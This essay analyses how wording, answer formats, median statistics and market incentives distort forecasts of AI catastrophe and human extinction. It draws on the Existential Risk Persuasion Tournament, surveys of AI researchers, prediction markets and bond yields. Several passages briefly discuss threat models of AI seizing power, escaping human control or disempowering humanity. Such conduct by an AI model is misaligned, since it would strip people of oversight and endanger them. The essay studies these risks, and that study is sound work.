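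Scope insensitivity distorts comparisons between separate panels most. If one panel forecasts a 10% loss of jobs to AI and another a 50% loss, and both mostly respond to the general idea of AI taking jobs, their figures will be too close together. Asking the same people about several sizes or dates makes the differences harder to overlook. The AI researchers who estimated the probability of HLMI within fixed numbers of years clearly took the longer period into account. Their median rose from 10% for ten years to 30% for twenty, whereas a constant yearly probability would have raised it only to 19%.

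Naming a particular size can also raise its judged probability, even when the size is unremarkable. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen note in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* that earlier studies found people tend to link words such as "possible" with extreme amounts and to overestimate the chance of those amounts. In their own experiments, most people predicted the middle, most frequent outcome, but still overestimated how likely it was. So when a forecast overestimates the probability of a huge effect of AI, the size of the effect may not be the cause.

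### The direction of the bias in AI forecasts

These laboratory effects do not show whether forecasts of severe AI outcomes are too high or too low. Governments and companies may act on AI forecasts, which could push estimates up, as in the orchard case. But the evidence is also ambiguous and the harm could reach the forecasters themselves, which could push estimates down, as in the pattern task. Forecasters also differ in which errors they most want to avoid. A safety researcher may dread failing to warn of a disaster, while an academic may worry more about raising a false alarm. If both held the same uncertain beliefs, the model of unequal costs predicts that the safety researcher would report a higher number than the academic. Rewarding accuracy could reduce both pressures, but it creates other problems when the outcome would change what money is worth.

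The bias is hard to identify from survey answers alone. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power", which Grace and colleagues call arguably the most sinister of the eleven, had a median answer below 50%. The researchers may have rated it less likely because it was unpleasant to contemplate, or because they had good technical reasons. For human extinction, a still more severe outcome, the format in which people state very small probabilities can have a far larger effect than the few percentage points found in the orchard experiment.

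## Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks, and general existential risk. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them, debated them in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method discussed in the next section.

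### Two sizes of disaster

The tournament had separate questions about AI catastrophe and AI extinction. *Catastrophe* meant that more than 10% of all humans died within five years. *Extinction* included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
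|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Extinction is a special case of catastrophe, because anything that reduced eight billion people to 5,000 by 2100 would have to kill a tenth of them within some five-year period. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 5.6 times that of extinction among superforecasters, and 4 times among AI experts. These medians imply that an AI catastrophe would have an 18% chance of ending in extinction according to superforecasters, and a 25% chance according to AI experts. Both percentages are rough, because a ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's own ratio.

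The two groups therefore disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The AI experts' median forecast is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction by 2100, so their implied probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction is only 1.4 times as high.

The fall is steeper for earlier dates. For 2030 it is a factor of 100 among superforecasters and 17.5 among AI experts. This would make sense if participants thought that AI in the 2020s might do enormous damage but would be too weak to cause human extinction.

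The gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts also depends on the source of the danger. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 4% for catastrophe and 0.074% for extinction, a factor of 54. By these figures, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is five times as likely to cause extinction, so either could accurately be called the greater danger.

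Participants who doubted that AI would kill everyone argued that doing so would be logistically difficult, since millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases or technologies that don't exist yet, or might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases, and other natural disasters total about 0.47% by 2100. But their median for extinction from any cause was 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Taken literally, these medians imply that the superforecasters thought humanity was more likely to die out from something not on the list than from AI.

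Medians alone can create such a gap. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to AI, another 3% to nuclear war and a third 3% to disease, and each gives zero to the other two dangers. The median for every danger is zero, but the median total is 3%. This probably explains only part of the gap, because participants who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others. Some superforecasters may also have been reluctant to put the total below 1%, as some may have been with Carlsmith's six premises.

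### How much weight the medians can bear

The AI experts' median for extinction comes from 29 people. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for it, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement see AI as a leading threat to humanity. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The makeup of the expert group matters more for the gap between the groups than for the fall from catastrophe to extinction, because nearly the same people answered both questions.

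Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate so far, based on 38 short-range questions.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. The median for catastrophe was 21 times the median for extinction among these superforecasters and 12.5 times among these experts, both larger ratios than in the full groups.

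All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. A follow-up questionnaire gives some idea of how much expectations about AI progress affect the forecasts. The 78 superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The median among about 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%.

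Adding "if general AI arrives" to a question can raise the forecast probability, but adding "and general AI arrives" cannot. Headlines often omit the "if" clause, which makes a conditional forecast look unconditional.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates and published the results in their 2023 report. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 2% estimate lies between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

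In a follow-up survey of the same group, the researchers first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to give their forecasts as a "1-in-X" chance. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are respectively 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the group's answers in percentages.

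This is a very large framing effect, but the researchers changed both the answer format and the examples, and either could have caused most of the difference. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 1% looks like the smallest answer above zero, and 1 in 30 million would be 0.0000033%, which few people would think of typing. The examples may also have suggested that very unlikely events have odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. Separating the two explanations would take two more groups, one that saw the rare examples and answered in percentages, and one that saw only common events and answered in "1 in X".

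The lower figure is hard to defend as a forecast, even though people had more help in giving it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. If that is roughly right, the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together is about 650 times too low, even before adding the risks from AI and nuclear weapons. Most people probably have only a sense that extinction is very unlikely, and they choose an answer that sounds very unlikely in the format they get.

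Comparisons between dangers changed much less with the answer format. The median for AI extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the form "1 in X". The survey may therefore indicate how large a part AI plays in people's worries about extinction, even though it provides almost no evidence about the size of the risk.

One of the institute's researchers thought experts and superforecasters would be harder to sway, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to reasoning about probabilities. Grace and colleagues suggest something similar about AI researchers, who have quantitative training. They also point out that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The opposite pattern would be more likely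 if practice with small probabilities led people to much lower figures.

The superforecasters' medians give this reply some support. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so they did not treat 1% as the lowest available answer. But the tournament's background material on AI extinction gave participants other possible anchors. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The effect of question format could also be much weaker than it was among the public and still matter a great deal. If the change of format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

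Settling this would require an experiment on experts and superforecasters. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which set out the institute's plans after the tournament, lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among five topics for further study. The institute does not appear to have published results on that topic since.

Very low estimates of the risk are the hardest to interpret. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of the AI researchers who answered gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%. Some may have meant that such outcomes are impossible, and others that the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. These differences do not affect the median, but they matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

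### Three wordings in the survey of AI researchers

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each AI researcher one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was about "future AI advances" causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second covered the same outcome, but only if caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, as IFLScience reported, covered the same outcome as the first, but only within 100 years.

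| Wording | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Deadline | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues describe the people in the last column in one place as giving more than 10% and in another as giving at least 10%. Only "at least" fits a median of 10%, because no more than half the answers can be higher than the median.)

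Every future that counts under the control or deadline wording also counts under the general one, so the general wording should have drawn the highest answers. Its answers were six points higher than those for the deadline wording, but the control wording drew higher answers still. The same happened in 2022, when the medians were 5% for the general wording and 10% for the control wording. AI Impacts suggested at the time that the difference could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging probability by resemblance that misled people about Linda.

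The 2023 sample was large enough to test the first explanation. If the wording had no effect, groups of 1,321 and 661 would still differ by four points or more about one time in ten. This is weak evidence of a reversal, although the matching result from 2022 strengthens it somewhat. The medians also exaggerate the difference. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can double when only a few percent of respondents move from one side of the middle to the other.

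If the reversal is real, unpacking could explain it. The control wording mentions a way AI could cause extinction that respondents to the general wording may not have thought of. One participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey raised the possibility of extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Respondents who cannot picture a mechanism may well give a low probability, and the phrase "inability to control" gives them at least part of one.

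But the control wording names one route and excludes all the others, so it does not properly test unpacking. It is more like the Istanbul question that added a Russian invasion of Poland. A proper test would ask another random group about extinction from "loss of control, deliberate misuse or any other effect of AI". If their answers were higher than those to the general wording, unpacking would be a good explanation, but if they were the same, chance or representativeness would be more likely.

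Another possibility is that AI researchers think of loss of control when they read "AI advances causing human extinction". The two wordings would then mean the same to them, and small differences in either direction would be unremarkable. But 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Anyone who thinks such misuse could cause extinction should give a higher probability under the general wording than under the control wording. Even if the four-point excess is due to chance, the general wording did not produce the higher answers we would expect from people with that concern.

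For another question in the same survey, all respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Only 38% gave at least 10% to the worst category, a lower share than under any of the three extinction wordings. This is surprising because "extremely bad" seems broader than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and assuming that the technology exists should make disaster more likely.

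Support theory predicts lower answers here because the form names four alternatives to the worst outcome. Partition dependence predicts the same, since five categories pull each answer towards 20% and a yes-or-no question pulls it towards 50%. Some respondents may also think humanity could lose power without the result being extremely bad. The published data could help decide between these explanations. The same people answered both questions, so researchers can count how many gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than they gave all extremely bad outcomes.

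### Deaths and disempowerment

The tournament's catastrophe and Carlsmith's existential catastrophe only partly overlap. If an AI-designed disease killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, that would be a catastrophe in the tournament, but it would not count in the survey of AI researchers or in Carlsmith's forecast. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left everyone alive, that could count in the survey as disempowerment as severe as extinction, but in the tournament it would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe.

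Broader definitions of existential catastrophe almost always include extinction. Hadshar compares the tournament's results with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates for existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Ord put the risk from AI at 10% by 2120, about 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Ord's longer deadline, broader definition and greater pessimism all raise his figure, and the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

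The tournament's arguments suggest that the definition could matter a lot. The difficulty of reaching people in remote places is a reason to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but not that it could take power, since governments rule countries without finding every villager. A forecaster who relies on that argument could give extinction 0.4% and permanent disempowerment 10% without contradiction. A forecaster who doubts that powerful AI is coming at all would give low figures for both.

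The effect of the broader definition is hard to measure by comparing forecasts from different groups of specialists. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the AI researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. If the broader definition accounted for the whole two-point gap, disempowerment without extinction would have a probability of 2%. But the researchers' deadline was also about 23 years later, and unlike the experts, they had not discussed the question for months or been rewarded for good forecasts. The only reliable way to isolate the effect of the definition would be to give the same people both questions.

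"Disempowerment" leaves more to personal judgement than a population threshold of 5,000 does. Respondents have to decide how much power humanity would need to lose, and whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be as bad as extinction. Carlsmith's last premise involves the second judgement. He gave it a probability of 95%, while Good Judgment's superforecasters gave it 40%. People who agree about what AI will do can therefore give very different answers to a question that includes disempowerment.

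### Forecasts from 2026

Recent surveys of people already interested in AI risk have produced much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for people working on AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times the AI researchers' 5%, and their mean was 34%. Question breadth cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because the events are nearly the same and the summit's deadline was earlier.

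*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher estimate. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Nate Soares gave a talk. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards. These respondents had chosen to attend and had just heard Soares, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, make his case.

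The Harvard question was also conditional, because it concerned the result of *unimpeded* AI development. Someone who gives 70% on that condition, but sees an even chance that governments or companies will hold development back, puts the overall risk at 35% plus whatever is added by the risk that remains if they do. The 70% and the tournament's 3% therefore come from different people and rest on different outcomes and policy assumptions.

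Part of the increase since 2022 could reflect rapid AI progress rather than the choice of respondents. However, the one comparison with a large sample and constant wording does not suggest that progress automatically raises such forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%.

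## Rewards for forecasts about outcomes that change what money is worth

The AI researchers who gave forecasts about human extinction each received $50 whatever they answered. Prediction markets reward accuracy, because traders profit when they are right and the price is wrong. But a price matches traders' beliefs only if a dollar is worth about as much to them whether or not the event happens. AI could make almost everyone rich or kill them, and in either case money would lose much or all of its value.

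### How the value of a dollar affects the price

Take a contract that costs c and pays $1 if an event happens. The buyer gains 1 − c if it happens and loses c if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of the event, m₁ the value of an extra dollar if it happens and m₀ the value if it doesn't. Buying breaks even when

p × m₁ × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × m₀ × c

and solving for the price gives

c = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

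If m₁ and m₀ are equal, the price is p. If traders see a 30% chance that AI will make people so rich that an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much, the price is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 cents. The traders have made no mistake, but someone who reads the price as a probability will think they see an 8% chance instead of 30%.

Inferring a belief from a price requires knowing how much the event would change the value of money. A price of 8 cents fits a belief of 8% if money keeps its value, 30% if money falls to a fifth of its value, and about 63% if it falls to a twentieth. The price can also overstate the belief. If traders would lose their jobs because of the event, and a dollar would then be worth three times as much to them, a 30% belief leads to a price of 56 cents.

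The extension rule still holds for these prices, so a contract on a broader event never costs less than one on a narrower event that it includes. But the ratio of the prices can be far from the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI passes some milestone and changes little, and a 20% chance that it passes the milestone and cuts the value of money to a fifth. A contract on the milestone costs about 40 cents, and a contract on the milestone together with the fall in money's value costs about 5 cents. The second event is 40% as likely as the first, but its contract costs only 12% as much.

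### Bets on extinction

m₁ is zero for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. A contract on extinction is therefore worth nothing to a selfish buyer, even if extinction is 90% likely.

The risk of extinction also affects the prices of other contracts. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has some value. Suppose traders see a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040, including a 10% chance that it kills everyone by then. Traders can collect only in the other 90% of futures, and it arrives in a third of those, so a contract that pays $1 if it arrives by 2040 trades at 33 cents instead of 40.

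One way around the problem is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, and for the pessimist to repay the money with interest if humanity survives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. That person should be willing to borrow $10 today and repay up to $20, because the expected repayment is only $10.

This works for such an extreme pessimist, but it hardly distinguishes the forecasts in the previous section. A 3% chance of extinction by 2100 justifies paying only about 0.04 percentage points more interest a year, and a 0.38% chance about 0.005. Any doubt about whether the borrower will repay would affect the interest rate far more.

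### Money tied up for years

A price can also stay wrong because traders can earn more elsewhere than by correcting it. Suppose an event ten years away has a 2% chance, everyone agrees on how to settle the contract, and money in a bank earns 4% a year. Somebody who sells "yes" at 20 cents has to put up the other 80 cents as security and will probably get $1 back after ten years. In the bank, the same 80 cents would grow to $1.18.

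In general, trading is unprofitable in both directions when the price lies between

p / (1 + i)ᵀ and 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + i)ᵀ

where i is the interest rate and T the number of years. In this example, buying loses money on average above about 1.4 cents and selling loses money below about 34 cents. If enthusiasts push the price to 25 cents, traders who know that the chance is 2% have no reason to push it back unless they expect somebody else to do so soon.

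The band is about 32 cents wide whatever the probability, but it widens as interest rates rise and narrows as the deadline approaches. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives a yield of 5.07% for ten-year US government bonds in early December. At that rate, the upper limit for the 2% event would be 40 cents. With a year left and interest at 4%, it is under 6 cents. A fall in price from 30 cents to 5 over nine years may therefore look like fading belief in AI even if nobody has changed their mind.

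Interest on open positions narrows the band. If a platform pays 3% when money earns 4% elsewhere, traders give up about 1% a year, and the band shrinks to between about 1.8 and 11 cents. If the platform pays the full 4%, the limits meet at 2 cents, ignoring fees and compensation for risk.

### Points and reputation

Platforms that pay in points don't tie up money, but the value of a good score can change with the outcome too. Let m₁ and m₀ now be the value of a good score if the event does or does not happen. A forecaster who believes p and reports x has an expected penalty under the Brier score of

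p × m₁ × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × m₀ × x²

and the x that makes this smallest is exactly the price formula. If a reputation for good forecasting would be worth a fifth as much once AI forecasts better than anyone, somebody who believes 30% does best by reporting 8%. For extinction, the best report is the lowest number the platform accepts. Many people no doubt answer honestly anyway, but the scoring gives them no reason to.

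Distant deadlines also weaken the incentive to forecast. A question about 2040 adds nothing to a forecaster's score for years, so forecasters who want to climb a ranking do better to work on questions that resolve next month. The forecast for 2040 may then go stale because few people update it.

### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

The market for government bonds is much larger than any prediction market, and traders there already bet on the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that its prices contain a forecast of AI. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both expectations should raise *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule,

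r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including for the risk of death), g is economic growth and σ is how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year takes the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues put a published AI forecast into a model of this kind. The yearly chance of transformative AI rose from 2% to 4% over three decades, and its arrival brought a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The three economists concluded that traders either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly wrong.

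This forecast is for either explosive growth or human extinction. It gives almost no information about which is more likely, since changing the chance of extinction in the model from 0% to 100% moves the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The forecast also covers only enormous changes. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that even an astounding 5% growth rate would be hard to detect in interest rates. AI could therefore do much of what people call transformative without proving traders wrong.

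Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but still far below what rapid transformation would imply. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points, almost exactly the rise since 2022, but Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation is the more likely cause of the rise. The ten-year real rate also rose, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026.

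Analysts disagree about how much of this year's rise in bond yields comes from expectations of growth. Real rates accounted for 0.66 points of a 0.72-point rise in five-year yields in the month to late September, which some take as a sign of a stronger economy (Phillips, 2026, *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*). A JPMorgan Private Bank strategist said investors may expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real rates to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Such borrowing can push rates up even if lenders don't expect a transformation. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth (The News International, 2026,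 *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*). If AI also accounted for a fifth of the whole rise since 2022, Chow and colleagues' model would imply less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

Some economists question whether expecting transformative AI should raise rates as the model predicts. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better and new goods. If a dollar in 2045 could buy a cure for ageing, people might save more for it, and rates would fall. In the price formula, m₁ would then be larger than m₀. By contrast, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that richer households will control more of the AI that replaces workers, which gives everyone a reason to compete for wealth beforehand. In that model, this competition raises one-year rates from about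 3% to between 10% and 16%.

There is also little evidence on how the fear of extinction affects saving. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on existential risk and real rates, so they rely on individual cases. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show that bond traders think this way about AI.

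Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although on the simple theory good news about AI should raise them. In a standard model, the fall could mean that traders lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points.

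In other explanations, traders may have become more optimistic about growth. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds. Alternatively, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that faster productivity growth may benefit holders of government debt, so good news about AI makes that debt more attractive. The direction in which yields move also depends on whether the released model is open, meaning that anyone can use and modify it, or closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release.

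Which releases counted as good news depended on the wording of a question. Andrews and Farboodi counted a release as good news if Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier, and bond yields fell mostly around those releases. But some of the "bad news" releases seemed to raise forecasts on other AI questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. Bond yields seem to respond to AI news, but turning their level into a probability requires assumptions that economists still dispute.

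### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can also reward forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. In *reciprocal scoring*, they divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Winners receive their money within weeks, so the incentive works even for events that would make money worthless or kill them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for dates after 2030.

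Forecasters who expect the other team to be accurate should submit their own best estimate, because it is also their best prediction of the other team's answer. But forecasters can also match each other without being accurate. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. If the prize depends only on matching, nobody gains by being the only one to switch to a different answer. The low-effort answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will work carefully and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

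Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil that would resolve within a month. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery decided who got the prizes.

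| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Zero is the lottery group's average error, and the unit is that group's standard deviation. The two groups with an incentive were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the one rewarded for matching.

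The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to match real outcomes. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that participants were predicting a more skilled group instead of one like their own. The superforecasters were also competing on real outcomes, whereas each team in a tournament about 2100 can only try to match the other team's forecasts.

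That matters most when both teams make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of some disaster, but a badly designed form leads most people on both teams to say 5%. Someone who notices the problem and answers 1% will miss the other team's median by four points, while someone who expects the mistake and answers 5% will get a perfect score. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model excludes this case because it assumes that forecasters' information is right on average. If everyone's information is off by the same amount, a bigger prize makes people work harder and agree more closely on the wrong number.

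Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But a forecaster may expect the other team to read an unusual argument and reject it. Reciprocal scoring then rewards leaving the argument out of the forecast, even if it is right. A strong record makes such a shared mistake less likely on questions like those that produced the record, and superforecasters built theirs mostly on questions about events a few months or years away.

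## Resolution disputes and questions decided by a panel

Reciprocal scoring spares organisers the trouble of finding out what happened. On most other questions somebody eventually has to decide, and forecasters earn their points or money by predicting the decision. It can differ from the facts in two ways, since a question may resolve no although the target event happened, or yes although it didn't. The chance of a yes is therefore

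P(yes) = P(event) × P(yes given event) + P(no event) × P(yes given no event)

A forecaster who wants a good score should report the whole sum, while most readers want only P(event). For likely events the difference is small. For rare ones the second term can be larger than the first. Suppose a question resolves yes 95% of the time if the event happens and 1% of the time if it doesn't:

| P(event) | First term | Second term | P(yes) | Share of P(yes) from the second term |
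|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.5% | 48% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.99% | 1.94% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.999% | 1.09% | 91% |

The last two events differ tenfold in probability, but the correct forecasts for the two questions differ by a factor of less than two. Many of the highest-stakes outcomes are in this range. Human extinction is the limiting case. Nobody would be left to settle the question, so the first term is zero and the question can resolve yes only by mistake.

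Readers can work backwards from a published forecast to the implied chance of the event if they know the two error rates. If the forecast is 3% and real events still resolve yes 95% of the time, the implied chance is 3.2% with no false yeses, 2.1% with a false-yes rate of 1%, and 1.1% with a rate of 2%. So a one-point change in the false-yes rate, which hardly anyone measures, can roughly halve the implied chance.

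### Who settles a question

On Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, others then have two hours to challenge the proposal with an equal bond. If nobody does, the result stands. A first challenge leads to a second proposal, and if someone challenges that too, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide the result. They debate for a day or two and then vote, which takes about 48 hours. Polymarket may also clarify the rules after trading has begun, as long as it doesn't change the question's "fundamental intent".

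UMA holders have one vote per token. Barron's (2026) put the value of all the tokens at roughly $46 million, which is less than the trading volume of some individual disputed markets. Volume counts every trade, so it overstates what anyone stands to win or lose. Kalshi has no outside vote and makes the final decision on all its markets. The rules for one of its AI contracts allow Kalshi to start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion" before it pays out. It can also correct a settlement afterwards. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes how Kalshi paid traders the full $1 after settling American football markets wrongly.

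When Kalshi can't decide how a question resolved, it can also settle at the last market price. Traders had bet on who would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where the rapper Cardi B danced but it was unclear whether she was singing. Kalshi paid everyone at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that Polymarket settled the same event differently. Because Kalshi used its last price as the outcome, scoring that price as a forecast against the settlement would show no error.

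Metaculus relies on its own staff to settle disputes. Forecasters can object in the comments under a question, and the staff can change the resolution or annul the question so that it doesn't count towards anyone's score.

### A bitcoin sale and its announcement

In the spring of 2026 Polymarket traders were betting on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that owns a great deal of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, its first sale since December 2022. Two proposals to settle the market as "no" were challenged, so UMA token holders voted on the question. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 98.6% of the voting power backed "no". Voting power is counted in tokens, so readers can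 infer little from that figure about how many people agreed.

Two traders who held "yes" are suing Polymarket over a clarification it added to its market on a bitcoin sale by Strategy. They allege that the new language in effect required public confirmation by 31 May, when the original question asked only for a sale by that date. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes their claim as breach of contract. A disclosure rule has some merit, because a market that can't resolve until the facts emerge may never be able to pay anyone, but the rule has to be in place before people trade.

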